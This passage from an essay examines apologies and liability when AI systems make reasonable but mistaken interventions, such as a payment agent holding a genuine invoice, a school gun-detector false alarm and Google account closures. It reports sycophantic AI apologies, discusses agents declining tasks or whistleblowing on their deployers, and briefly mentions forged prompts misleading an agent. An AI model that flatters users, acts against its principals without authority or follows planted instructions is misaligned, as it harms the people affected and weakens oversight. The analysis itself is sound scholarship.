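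The promise not to repeat the act raises a separate difficulty. According to *What Goes On When We Apologize?*, an apology makes the speaker accountable to the victim for complying in future with the obligation they violated. But a promise about the future can't be essential to every apology. In *The Apologetic Stance*, Helmreich (2015) describes a son who apologises to his dying father for an old insult. The apology can be sincere and worth having even though the two will have no further dealings.

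An intervener can also promise more after a false alarm, because it usually produces new evidence. The resident now knows that the killer has a twin and what that twin sounds like. The resident can therefore keep a promise not to make this mistake about the twin again, while remaining ready to strike a real attacker.

### Refusing to treat the harm as acceptable

Helmreich's dissertation gives a detailed account of apologies for blameless harm. In one case, a driver brakes hard for what looks like an object in the road, and the passenger spills scalding coffee on herself. It turns out to be an optical illusion that no driver could have detected. The passenger saw everything and knows that the driver was not at fault, so "sorry" gives her no new information, and it is hard to see what it could add.

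Helmreich starts from the idea that decent people are always trying not to harm others, and that we expect them to treat us as people it would be bad to harm. A driver who scalds a passenger and carries on chatting treats her as though it was fine to have scalded her, whatever he privately thinks. This insults her even if he doesn't mean to. By apologising, he interrupts what he was doing and refuses to accept what he did, and he addresses this refusal to her as something he owes her.

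An apology for a justified act should not admit fault or pledge to repent. This explains why a victim will often say "there's no need to apologise" but would have minded if the other person had walked off in silence. She is turning down a confession, which would have been out of place, but she still accepts the acknowledgement.

Helmreich thinks that payment alone often fails to remove the insult. Someone who knocks a stranger over and hands them a few dollars for a bandage seems to treat the injury as something with a price. The Palestinian philosopher Sari Nusseibeh once slightly injured an elderly woman in a car accident that everyone agreed was not his fault. Local custom required him to meet her relatives, apologise and offer them millions of dollars, an absurd sum that showed the injury had no price. Custom also required the relatives to refuse the money.

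Deliberate harms are harder for this account to explain. Helmreich imagines someone who takes a neighbour's taxi to get a patient to an emergency room, making the neighbour miss a flight and a job interview. The person who took the taxi knew that the neighbour would lose something and judged the loss worth it, so it is unclear how they can now refuse to accept it. Helmreich replies that the loss was an unwanted side effect, which the person would have avoided if there had been another way to reach the hospital.

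That reply works for the neighbour who broke a door because of a smell of gas, but it doesn't quite fit the resident, who meant to hit the person in the doorway. But the resident did not mean to hit an innocent person, and can refuse to accept having done that. A false alarm makes the apology easier in one respect, because the neighbour and the resident have nothing to be glad about, whereas the person who took the taxi saved a patient and must be partly glad to have taken it.

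Helmreich claims that an apology is one way to avoid the insult, and allows that there may be others. This seems right. If the resident sat with the twin every evening for a month without apologising, the twin would be unlikely to complain that the resident had treated her injury as acceptable.

### Apologising for one's own sake

In *Apology as Self-Repair*, Marc A. Cohen (2018) argues that an apology can also repair the person who makes it. He argues that apologising can counteract agent-regret by "externalising" the act, an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Roughly, the speaker still performed the act but no longer identifies with it. Cohen's main example is a real American veteran of the Iraq war who contacted a family he and his unit had gravely injured, because he wanted to apologise.

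The former Marine Lu Lobello fits this description. Fresh Air's *Iraq Vet Seeks Atonement For Early War Tragedy* (2012) is an interview with him and the journalist Dexter Filkins. On 8 April 2003, during a firefight at a Baghdad intersection, three cars kept coming towards Lobello's unit. The Marines mistook the people inside for attackers and opened fire. The cars were carrying the Kachadoorians, who were trying to get home. The Marines killed Margaret Kachadoorian's husband and two sons and wounded her daughter Nora in the shoulder.

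Years later, Lobello found Margaret and Nora living two hours from him in California. He wrote and deleted about 25 drafts of a message, then sent a video instead. He told the interviewer that he wanted to apologise "without giving the impression" that the Marines had done something they shouldn't have. When he visited, the women told him not to cry and to sit down. Margaret said the family forgave him and asked whether he was all right now.

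Lobello said that their forgiveness "meant the world" to him and helped the story that played through his head, but had not changed his symptoms of post-traumatic stress. One case can't show how well apologies help the people who make them, but this one suggests that the effect can be modest.

Margaret's question also shows a danger in apologising for this reason. The family had lost three men, and for a moment she was looking after one of the people who had shot at them. If an apology is mainly for the speaker's benefit, the victim has to help the speaker feel better. Lobello seems to have avoided this by staying in touch. When neighbours harassed the family, he drove up to advise them and later spent four hours with them in court.

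Externalising an act is in some tension with owning it. Apologising could help someone like Patricia, the driver who killed a motorcyclist, only if she said "I did this" before saying "this is not who I am".

### What a truthful apology would say

Someone who apologises for a justified but mistaken interference should say what they did and how it harmed the other party. They should explain the evidence they acted on, make clear that the harmed party did nothing wrong (if that is true), and offer whatever repair they are prepared to make.

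In the payment case, suppose that the invoice gave new bank details, which nobody could confirm in time. The manufacturer might write:

> We held your $200,000 invoice because the AI agent that handles our payments rated it as probably fraudulent. The invoice gave new bank details that we could not confirm by the due date. It was genuine, and you had done nothing wrong. We cost you $30,000 by holding it, and we are sorry that we did this to you. We have released the payment and will also pay you the $30,000. If the delay has cost you anything else, our head of accounts can approve a further payment. We have now confirmed your bank details, so they will not hold up another invoice.

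The message does not say that anyone was careless, because no one was. The manufacturer makes only one promise about future invoices, which concerns these bank details and which it can keep. It does not promise never to hold a genuine invoice again, because some false alarms are unavoidable.

"We would do the same again" is true, but the manufacturer doesn't need to volunteer it. The supplier can work it out from the explanation, and if they ask, the manufacturer should answer honestly. The message also leaves out "we are sorry if you were inconvenienced", which casts doubt on a loss the manufacturer knows about. And it doesn't blame the software, since the manufacturer chose to use it.

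Before sending this, the manufacturer has to find out whether the agent made the checks it should have. If it doesn't know yet, it should say so. An organisation may also have something to confess when the person who acted does not. Lobello thought his unit had done what any Marines would have done. But Filkins said that American forces later learned to put up signs in Arabic and to shoot at engines instead of drivers. The people who planned the earlier operations might owe the Kachadoorians a different apology from Lobello's, one that admits they could have prepared better.

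### Apologies with and without money

Many organisations avoid apologising because they fear that a court will treat the apology as an admission. Most American states have therefore passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. Studies conflict on whether these laws reduce what doctors pay.

*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of earlier research, describes a study by Ho and Liu of 36 states with apology laws. Using a national database, they found that malpractice payments were $32,342, or 13%, lower in states with these laws than in states without them.

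Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found a less encouraging result in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). They obtained eight years of claims from a large insurer, covering 90% of American physicians in one specialty. Among physicians who did not regularly perform surgery, apology laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment, but they made no substantial difference among surgeons.

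The second study is the better guide to whether patients sue, because Ho and Liu's database includes only cases that ended in a payment. McMichael and colleagues suggest that an apology may tell patients about an error they hadn't known about, and many of the laws protect only expressions of sympathy, not explanations of what went wrong. But neither study observed which doctors apologised; both measured the effect of changing the law, which may be quite different from the effect of hearing a good apology.

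In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began to investigate injuries promptly, tell patients what it found, and apologise and offer compensation where the care had been inappropriate. A 2010 paper by Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the periods before and after the full programme began. New claims fell by about 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell by about 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75.

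The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of this period, so the programme may not account for the whole decline at the hospital. The programme also combined disclosure, apology and money. When the hospital concluded that its doctors had given reasonable care, it explained this to the patient but defended the claim instead of paying. The study is therefore good evidence that candour about mistakes need not lead to many more lawsuits, but it provides little evidence of how patients would respond to "we acted reasonably, we are sorry, and here is the money".

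In an experiment at the ride-hailing company Uber, Basil Halperin, Benjamin Ho, John List and Ian Muir tested the effects of apologies and money separately on 1.5 million riders whose trips had been late. They randomly assigned riders to receive no message or one of several kinds of apology, with or without a $5 coupon, and tracked how much the riders used the service. The most effective apology came with a coupon. Apologies without money had little effect, and some were worse than sending no message, particularly repeated apologies and those that promised to do better.

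The result about promises fits the argument for leaving them out of apologies, because a rider who has read "we will do better" has more reason to be annoyed by the next late car. But the experiment measured whether people kept buying rides, which is a poor test of whether an apology gave them what they were due. Few riders had lost much, and none had a personal relationship with Uber.

Money can also make things worse. Pino-Emhart imagines a shopper who jumps a queue and then offers to pay for the other person's groceries. Between strangers, the offer could look like an attempt to buy the other person off, whereas a box of chocolates would be fine between friends. The supplier probably cares most about the $30,000 and would be irritated by a warm letter without it. The twin might find a cheque with no note almost as bad as no cheque.

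### Can an AI system apologise?

The payment agent could easily have written the manufacturer's message, but it is less clear whether "we are sorry" would then be an apology and, if so, whose apology it would be.

An agent may be able to apologise without feeling regret. Helmreich argues that countries and companies can apologise sincerely without any feelings, because sincerity depends mainly on commitments and dispositions to act. If an apology had to express a feeling, someone who owed one would have to wait until the feeling arrived, yet we expect people to apologise promptly. Helmreich does not discuss AI, but if a company can apologise without feeling regret, a lack of feeling alone can't rule out an apology from an AI system.

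Commitment is a bigger obstacle. Helmreich holds that people who apologise must accept that they owe the other person something, be disposed to act accordingly for that reason, and give the other person a right to hold them to it. Suppose the agent apologises to the supplier in March, keeps no record of the apology, and holds the April invoice because of the same bank details. The supplier would naturally object that the agent had already apologised. If nothing about the agent's conduct had changed, the March apology did not commit it to anything. The agent also has no money of its own to pay the $30,000.

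Many chatbot apologies fail for a simpler reason. The chatbot would have apologised whether or not it had done anything, so the apology is not a response to the harm. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that when a user questioned a correct answer, the language model Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. Newer systems may do much better, but this is the tendency to check for.

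Helmreich's "interview apology" raises a related doubt. Jack reveals a secret of Jill's. When she questions him, he says that he did it, that it was wrong, that he regrets it and that he won't do it again. He has given her all the information an apology might contain, but he has only answered her questions and still hasn't apologised. Much the same is true of a chatbot that expresses regret only after a user complains.

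A defender of AI apologies can fairly answer that these are faults of particular systems. An agent could discover its own false alarm, contact the supplier without being asked, release the money, and keep a record that changes how it handles the next invoice. That would do much of what Helmreich thinks an apology does. Marc Cohen's description would be harder to meet, because an agent without agent-regret has nothing in itself to repair.

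Even then, the supplier could hold the agent to its word only if the manufacturer stood behind it. For now, the message is best treated as the manufacturer's apology, delivered by the agent much as a clerk might sign a letter for the firm. It counts as an apology if the manufacturer authorised it and will honour it, but not if nobody there knows about it or would act on it.

People respond differently to different kinds of AI apology. In *Who's Sorry Now*, a 2025 experiment by Zahra Ashktorab and colleagues, 162 online participants compared pairs of chatbot apologies, which were either routine, explanatory or empathetic. Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy when the chatbot had made a biased remark and had no clear preference when it had made something up.

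The experiment covered only errors and measured only which message people liked, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a justified act or whether they would forgive a real loss. Still, the finding that people often prefer an explanation is encouraging, because an AI system can offer one without pretending to feel anything. The explanation also has to be accurate, so the manufacturer should base it on records of the checks the agent actually made, not on the reasons the agent gives when the supplier complains.

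## Who pays now when an AI system intervenes by mistake?

An AI system can already set off an armed search or permanently lock somebody out of their email. For the two false alarms that journalists have documented best, there is no public record of any payment to those harmed.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert Gun Detect, an AI system that scans images from the school's cameras, flagged something in his hand as a possible gun. The alert gave a probability of 90%, according to a press release from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), which represents Allen and three friends.

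The Banner, a local news site, reported that Omnilert's own reviewers also thought the image showed a gun and passed it to the school district. A timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) starts with the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. According to the students' complaint, police drew their guns, ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

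Asking a person to check an image requires little evidence because the check takes a minute or two, but pointing a gun at a teenager requires much more. According to The Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which had required a call to the police. So the 90% in this alert was probably much weaker evidence than the 90% in the payment case, where we assumed that the estimate was accurate. Other alerts may have carried lower figures, but anyone who knew the system's record had good reason to check before calling the police.

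The police said that officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be true of the officers in the cars, but a facilitator from their own department had helped to cancel the alert seventeen minutes before they arrived. This is close to the problem of the bad briefing in *Ashley*. The search may have been a reasonable mistake for each officer, given what that officer had heard, but not for the department, given what its staff knew between them.

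The principal offered the students counselling, and the district retrained its staff. In Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*, the superintendent calls the incident "truly unfortunate" and adds that the program "did what it was supposed to do". Neither remark accepts responsibility for the mistake. Allen's grandfather said a month later that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had stopped him.

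The four students sued on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's page about the case, lists the company, the county, the board of education and individual officials as defendants. The students accuse Omnilert of negligence. They want damages and an order barring the district from using such systems until it has proper procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations.

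The students' case depends heavily on the cancellation. If the principal had called the police at 7:04, before anyone had reviewed the image, they would have gone through the same ordeal but had a much weaker claim. Amy Hadley faced the same difficulty after police gassed her house in South Bend.

### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 a San Francisco father photographed his son's infected groin to track the swelling. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) calls him Mark. When a nurse then asked for pictures before a video appointment, his wife sent some of his. His phone had also copied the photographs to Google's servers, where an AI tool for finding previously unknown images of child abuse flagged them. A human moderator would then have reviewed them, and Google closed his account and reported him.

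Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, as well as his phone number, which he needed to log in to other services. The police searched everything in the account and concluded that "no crime occurred". He sent Google their report, but Google still refused to restore the account, citing a second item, a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought it was probably a family moment from one morning. A lawyer told him what a lawsuit might cost, and he decided it was "probably not worth $7,000".

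The reporter Kashmir Hill saw the photographs of the infection and thought it understandable that Google had flagged them. So Google may well have had good evidence when it first acted. But new evidence can end an evidence-relative justification. Once detectives with access to the whole account had cleared Mark, Google had much less reason to keep it closed. Google could also have reversed the closure, as is possible in the payment case but never was for the mistaken resident.

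A father in Houston had almost the same experience in the same week. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that Hill later said neither man had got his account back, though one had retrieved some of the data that Google gave the police. A mother in Colorado recovered her account after four months, once the Times had raised her case with Google.

Google now promises up to two reviews of an appeal in these cases, and reinstatement if the appeal succeeds. It may still refuse to let people download their data from a closed account. In 2021 it closed more than 270,000 accounts over suspected child abuse material. Nobody outside the company knows how many of these closures were mistakes, but even one in a thousand would affect about 270 people, and few of them would get help from a newspaper.

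### Why users rarely win

American law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material once they know about it, but not to look for it. It protects them from lawsuits over those reports unless they acted with intentional misconduct, recklessness or malice. This resembles the immunity for teachers and doctors who report suspected abuse, except that software may write and send the report without anyone reading it first.

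*Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a user whose lawsuit got further than most. The user, Lawshe, stored legal adult pornography with Verizon. Verizon's contractor compared customers' files with a list of known images, using a short code computed from each file. Two of Lawshe's files matched. The list described one as "apparent" abuse material and the other as "unconfirmed", and the contractor reported both automatically. In its second report, the contractor stated that it had viewed the entire image and that the image showed a young child. Lawshe says both statements were false. Police arrested him based on that report, and he later got the charges dropped.

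In February 2025 a federal judge held that the immunity covered the first report but not the second. The judge reasoned that an "unconfirmed" label did not amount to knowledge of an apparent crime, and that claiming to have viewed an image nobody had viewed could count as malice. The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, and the judge then cancelled the ruling at their request. Lawshe may therefore have received money for a mistaken automated report, but if so, it was for a careless match against a list. The cancelled ruling is also little help to anyone who brings a similar claim later.

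Pfefferkorn thinks the ruling was dangerous, although she accepts that false reports "cost the provider nothing but cost the user dearly". Services file tens of millions of reports a year, too many for courts to examine one by one. The law also doesn't require services to search for this material, so they might stop if users could sue. These are strong reasons not to allow a lawsuit over every report, but immunity leaves services with little reason to avoid false ones. Amazon admitted in early 2026 that it had over-reported when screening AI training data, to avoid missing anything, and that many of its reports were false positives.

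The reporting immunity does not cover closing an account, but users who sue over that usually lose too. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services when they decide what user content to carry. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230's Application to Account Terminations, CSAM, and More*, describes two decisions from 16 March 2026. In California, a businessman whose advertisements Google had suspended lost because of Section 230. In Pennsylvania, a man accused a livestreaming company of closing his account and taking $10,000. The judge was not ready to apply Section 230, but the man still lost, partly because the company's terms let it close accounts and waived damages. *Google Can Terminate Account Based on CSAM Allegations* (Goldman, 2024) reports an earlier case in which a woman sued unsuccessfully after her Google account was closed over alleged child abuse material. Given these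 outcomes, Mark was probably right not to spend $7,000 on a lawsuit.

Neither protection would help much in the payment case, because one concerns reports of child abuse and the other concerns content that users post. The supplier's claim over the held invoice would therefore depend on ordinary private law.

### What developers let an agent do

The gun detector and the image classifier did what their operators set them up to do. An AI agent might also resist, meaning that it declines, pauses, blocks or reports something its user or operator wants done. As of early December 2026, no publicly reported case of mistaken resistance by an AI agent has led to a payment to the person it harmed.

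A small Canadian case suggests how a court might treat a company that uses an AI agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had misstated the rules for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and treated it as part of the airline's website.

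Cases of resistance may be rare partly because developers discourage its more dramatic forms. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its AI model, allows Claude to raise concerns, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. For now, however, Claude should basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may use a reporting channel if someone with the authority to permit it has done so.

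OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, takes a similar position on different grounds. It forbids models from adopting goals that neither their instructions nor the document gives them, such as enforcing the law through whistleblowing. A model may still refuse to help with something harmful.

Neither Anthropic's constitution for Claude nor OpenAI's Model Spec provides for compensating anyone. Anthropic wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them without excessive anxiety, and warns that unhelpful responses also have downsides. The Model Spec instructs models to avoid errors and be open about uncertainty.

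By these standards, the payment agent behaved well when it held the money and told the manufacturer why. It would have overstepped by reporting the supplier to the police without permission. The rules keep the decision with the manufacturer, which can look at the invoice and overrule the agent. They offer less protection to the supplier, which is not part of the conversation and may learn of the hold only when the money fails to arrive.

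Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) would give agents a larger role. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, they propose letting an agent report the company that made or deployed it. The agent would normally go to an internal compliance office first, and to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter was urgent. Someone would then check that the claim was coherent and that reliable evidence did not contradict it. They acknowledge that the law still has to settle who is liable for a wrongful report. That gap matters even if their system works perfectly, because a report can pass every check and still be false.

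### Can the supplier sue the AI company?

The supplier in the payment case lost $30,000 and might sue the company that provided the agent. To win in negligence, the supplier would have to show that the company was careless in designing, testing or selling the agent. That may be hard, because the agent made every check a careful payments clerk would make, and one false alarm does not show that its 90% estimate was wrong.

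Even a careless company would have a second defence. Courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from 1973, contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory could recover for the metal that spoiled in its furnace, including the lost profit on that metal, but not for the profit on further batches it would have processed if the power had stayed on. The supplier's $30,000 is like the lost profit on those further batches.

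The rule exists partly because a single cut cable could otherwise lead to claims from every business in the district. That worry is weak here, since holding one invoice has one obvious victim. Judges also make exceptions, chiefly where the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant, as a professional adviser does. But the AI company has never dealt with the supplier, so that exception is unlikely to apply.

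Under product liability, someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness or other fault. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in its terms. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

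The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes

If police in Europe handcuffed a student because of a false gun alert, and the student developed a diagnosed psychological condition, the directive would cover that kind of harm. A parent in Mark's position could cite the destruction of family photographs, but he would have to argue that a defect destroyed them, rather than the company's decision to close his account.

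The supplier, however, cannot claim under the directive, because it is a company and only natural persons can. A self-employed supplier would qualify as a natural person, but the loss would be purely financial, which does not count as damage. There may also be no defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and an agent that is right nine times out of ten and accurately describes its own reliability may not be defective. This last difficulty affects every reasonable mistake by an AI system, because the directive imposes strict liability for defects, not for mistakes as such.

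American law is less settled about software and no more favorable to the supplier. Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have disagreed about whether it covers software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenage user. A bill introduced in the Senate that year would classify AI systems as products. Even where software counts as a product, most American courts do not allow a product liability claim for purely financial loss.

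### The manufacturer's broken promise

The supplier's best claim is an ordinary one for breach of contract, because the manufacturer promised to pay $200,000 by a certain date and did not. In the common law, liability for breaking a contract usually doesn't depend on fault, so the manufacturer cannot escape it by showing that its suspicion was reasonable. It also cannot escape by blaming the AI agent, just as it could not by blaming a clerk.

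The harder question is how much the supplier can recover. California's Civil Code sets damages for failing to pay money at the sum due plus interest, and the default rate for a broken contract is 10% a year. If the payment arrived thirty days late, the interest would be:

$200,000 × 0.10 × 30/365 = $1,644

English law is more generous. A business can claim interest on a late payment at eight percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. It may also recover further losses if both sides could have foreseen them when they made the contract. Suppose the supplier lost a profitable order because it had no cash to buy materials. If it had warned the manufacturer beforehand that a late payment could cause this, it would have a good claim for the whole $30,000. Without a warning, the manufacturer could reply that it couldn't have foreseen the loss, because most businesses can borrow for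 a month.

The contract may also change who pays. A manufacturer that uses an AI agent to screen invoices might insist on a clause allowing it to delay payment of a suspicious invoice while it checks. The delay would then not be a breach, as long as the manufacturer kept to the terms of the clause.

| Rule that applies | Manufacturer pays | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|
| Interest only, as in California | $1,644 | $28,356 |
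| Foreseeable losses, after a clear warning, as in England | $30,000 | $0 |
| A contract that permits the hold | $0 | $30,000 |

### Could the manufacturer pass the cost on?

If the manufacturer does have to pay, it may want the AI company to reimburse it. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic make this difficult. They have generally capped the company's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. A manufacturer that pays $1,000 a month for its agent could recover at most about $12,000, and only if the AI company had broken a promise, which it wouldn't have done if the agent worked as described. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but an AI company has little reason to accept unlimited liability for payments its software might delay.

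Insurance does not reliably cover these losses. An ordinary business liability policy covers injury and property damage, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Professional liability policies may cover financial loss, but usually only when it results from errors in services the insured sells. The manufacturer was paying a bill, so such a policy probably would not apply.

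A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy would help if the agent's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85% and honest suppliers had suffered as a result. It would help much less if the agent had performed as expected and this invoice was one of its expected errors.

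The supplier's own insurance policies are unlikely to help either. Business interruption insurance usually requires physical damage, and credit insurance protects against customers who never pay, but this customer only paid late.

Today, the AI company would almost certainly pay nothing. The manufacturer would owe some interest, but would owe the full $30,000 only if the law allowed wider damages and the supplier could show that the loss was foreseeable. Ordinarily, the supplier would have given no warning and negotiated no special protection, so it would bear most of the loss itself.

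## How should the cost of an AI's reasonable mistake be shared?

After an AI system harms someone, a public statement is much more common than a payment. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) studied what followed 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI harms. In 51% of them, whoever caused the harm made a statement, but only 6% mentioned compensation. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it misses private settlements, but these probably wouldn't close the gap.

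If the supplier in the payment case should get its $30,000, the AI agent can't pay, because it has no money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so any duty has to fall on somebody else. Unlike the mistaken resident, who struck in self-defence, the agent had nothing of its own at stake and held the invoice to protect the manufacturer.

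The resident had seconds to decide, but the company that developed the agent had months to test it on thousands of old invoices and settle how readily it should hold one. The same settings then apply wherever the agent runs. A clerk who holds one invoice with a 90% chance of fraud will probably be right, but if an agent holds a hundred such invoices, the chance that all of them are fraudulent is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

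So the developer and its customers could be almost certain that some honest suppliers would lose money, although nobody knew which ones. They are more like Bazargan's walker, who knew that the cabin's owner would lose a window, than like the resident. Steel's suggestion that compensation makes a risky activity easier for others to accept also fits better here, because running a payment agent is a planned activity, not an emergency.

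### What each rule rewards

Suppose the developer has to pay for mistaken holds but not for frauds that its agent lets through. In the payment case, holding the invoice then costs the developer $3,000 on average, and paying it costs the developer nothing. The developer would spend the least by building an agent that pays every invoice, even though paying an invoice like this one would cost the manufacturer $180,000 on average.

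If the developer also has to pay for missed frauds, sending costs it $180,000 on average, so it has a strong reason to build an agent that holds.

| The developer pays for | Average cost of holding | Average cost of sending | Cheapest policy for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken holds only | $3,000 | $0 | Send everything |
| Missed frauds only | $0 | $180,000 | Hold anything at all suspicious |
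| Both | $3,000 | $180,000 | Hold if the chance of fraud is above about 13% |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | Whatever customers prefer |

Only the rule that covers both mistakes leads to the 13% threshold, which minimises the combined loss to the manufacturer and the supplier.

But the manufacturer could face both costs instead of the developer. It already loses $200,000 if its agent pays a fraudster. If it also had to compensate honest suppliers for mistaken holds, it would have good reason to choose an accurate agent and configure it sensibly. The law would need to add only one duty instead of two. This seems to me the best reason for making the manufacturer the first to compensate the supplier.

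British payment firms already face a version of both costs. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse victims of some scams in which fraudsters trick people into sending them money. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains a companion rule that lets a firm delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The firm must cover any interest and charges that the delay causes its customer, even if the suspicion was reasonable.

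A firm owes far less for a mistaken delay than for a fraud it fails to stop, because it does not have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment, and its duty is to the payer, not to the person waiting for the money. If a firm had to repay a $200,000 fraud in full but owed only $1,600 for a mistaken delay, it would save money by holding any payment with more than a 0.8% chance of fraud. The regulator therefore limits delays in other ways. It warns firms that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, and expects them to release the money as soon as they establish that they should.

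### The developer, the business or the user?

The main argument for charging the developer is that it shaped the agent's threshold for interfering and can correct a fault for every customer at once. The idea has political support, since the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that this could lead to conflicts over who pays.

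The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning organisation, wants developers of the most powerful models to be strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It compares their work to blasting and storing explosives, and argues that victims cannot see developers' carelessness and so cannot prove it. A late payment is not a catastrophe, so the comparison gives little support to the supplier's claim for compensation. Strict liability for catastrophes alone would also give developers a reason to build systems that refuse too much.

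*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes another legal route, in which courts make developers give up profits they made unjustly at other people's expense. But the developer's gain, like the shipowner's in *Vincent*, is a poor measure of what it owes, because a developer that charges $1,000 a month has not made $30,000 from holding this invoice.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, think strict liability for all AI would strangle innovation, and would make even negligence harder to prove. American courts often use the Hand formula, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution if the probability of a loss (*P*) times its size (*L*) is greater than the cost of the precaution (*B*). Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social value of AI innovation (*U*), so that an omission is negligent only if:

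*P* × *L* > *B* + *U*

Suppose a $100 phone call would remove a 10% chance that a supplier loses $30,000. On the usual test, not calling is negligent because the expected loss of $3,000 is more than the $100 cost of the call. If a court put the value of innovation at $5,000, not calling would become reasonable. This is hard to accept, because the agent would be just as innovative if somebody made the call. Courts would then treat some careless mistakes as reasonable, and more suppliers would have no claim.

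The developer also knows little about any particular supplier. It cannot tell whether a delay will cost $300 or $30,000, but the manufacturer can ask. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours holding the deployer, the business using the agent, responsible because it can usually configure, restrict and shut down the agent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a business needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will come about. This answers a manufacturer who might object that it could not have predicted what the agent would do. Even without knowing that this invoice would cause trouble, the manufacturer could know that its agent would sometimes hold an honest supplier's money.

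Businesses can also insure against some of these losses. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes an American policy that covers a firm's own losses and third-party claims when, for example, an AI tool exceeds its authority or produces inaccurate outputs. As with Armilla's policy, a buyer would need to check whether it covers ordinary false alarms.

After paying the supplier, the manufacturer should be able to recover part of the cost from the developer if the agent was worse than advertised. Suppose 25 of every hundred invoices that the agent rates at 90% turn out to be genuine, instead of 10. The developer should pay the $450,000 that the extra 15 mistakes cost.

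When an agent works for an individual instead of a business, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests making the user strictly liable under a law modelled on the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, regardless of fault. But it concedes that a user may have had no warning that the agent was dangerous. The comparison also fits false alarms poorly, because an agent that refuses on good evidence is working as its developer intended and has not escaped anyone's control.

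*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that users have usually been held liable because they controlled the results of older generative tools through repeated prompts and choices. That argument is weaker for more autonomous agents, so it makes sense to ask who could have reversed the agent's decision.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that refuses a request must give its reasons. In many cases the user could then override the refusal, but only by accepting liability. They would not allow this when obeying would endanger other people.

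They do not say who should pay if the user accepts a refusal that turns out to be mistaken, but their approach suggests an answer. A manufacturer that reads the agent's reasons and leaves the hold in place has adopted the agent's decision. If the developer designed the agent so that nobody could release the payment, the developer should bear more of the cost.

### Whoever misled the agent, and whoever it protects

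If a rival of the supplier had sent the agent a forged fraud warning, the rival should pay first. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a malicious prompt can shift liability to the person who wrote it, although a developer may still share it if they carelessly made the tool easy to exploit.

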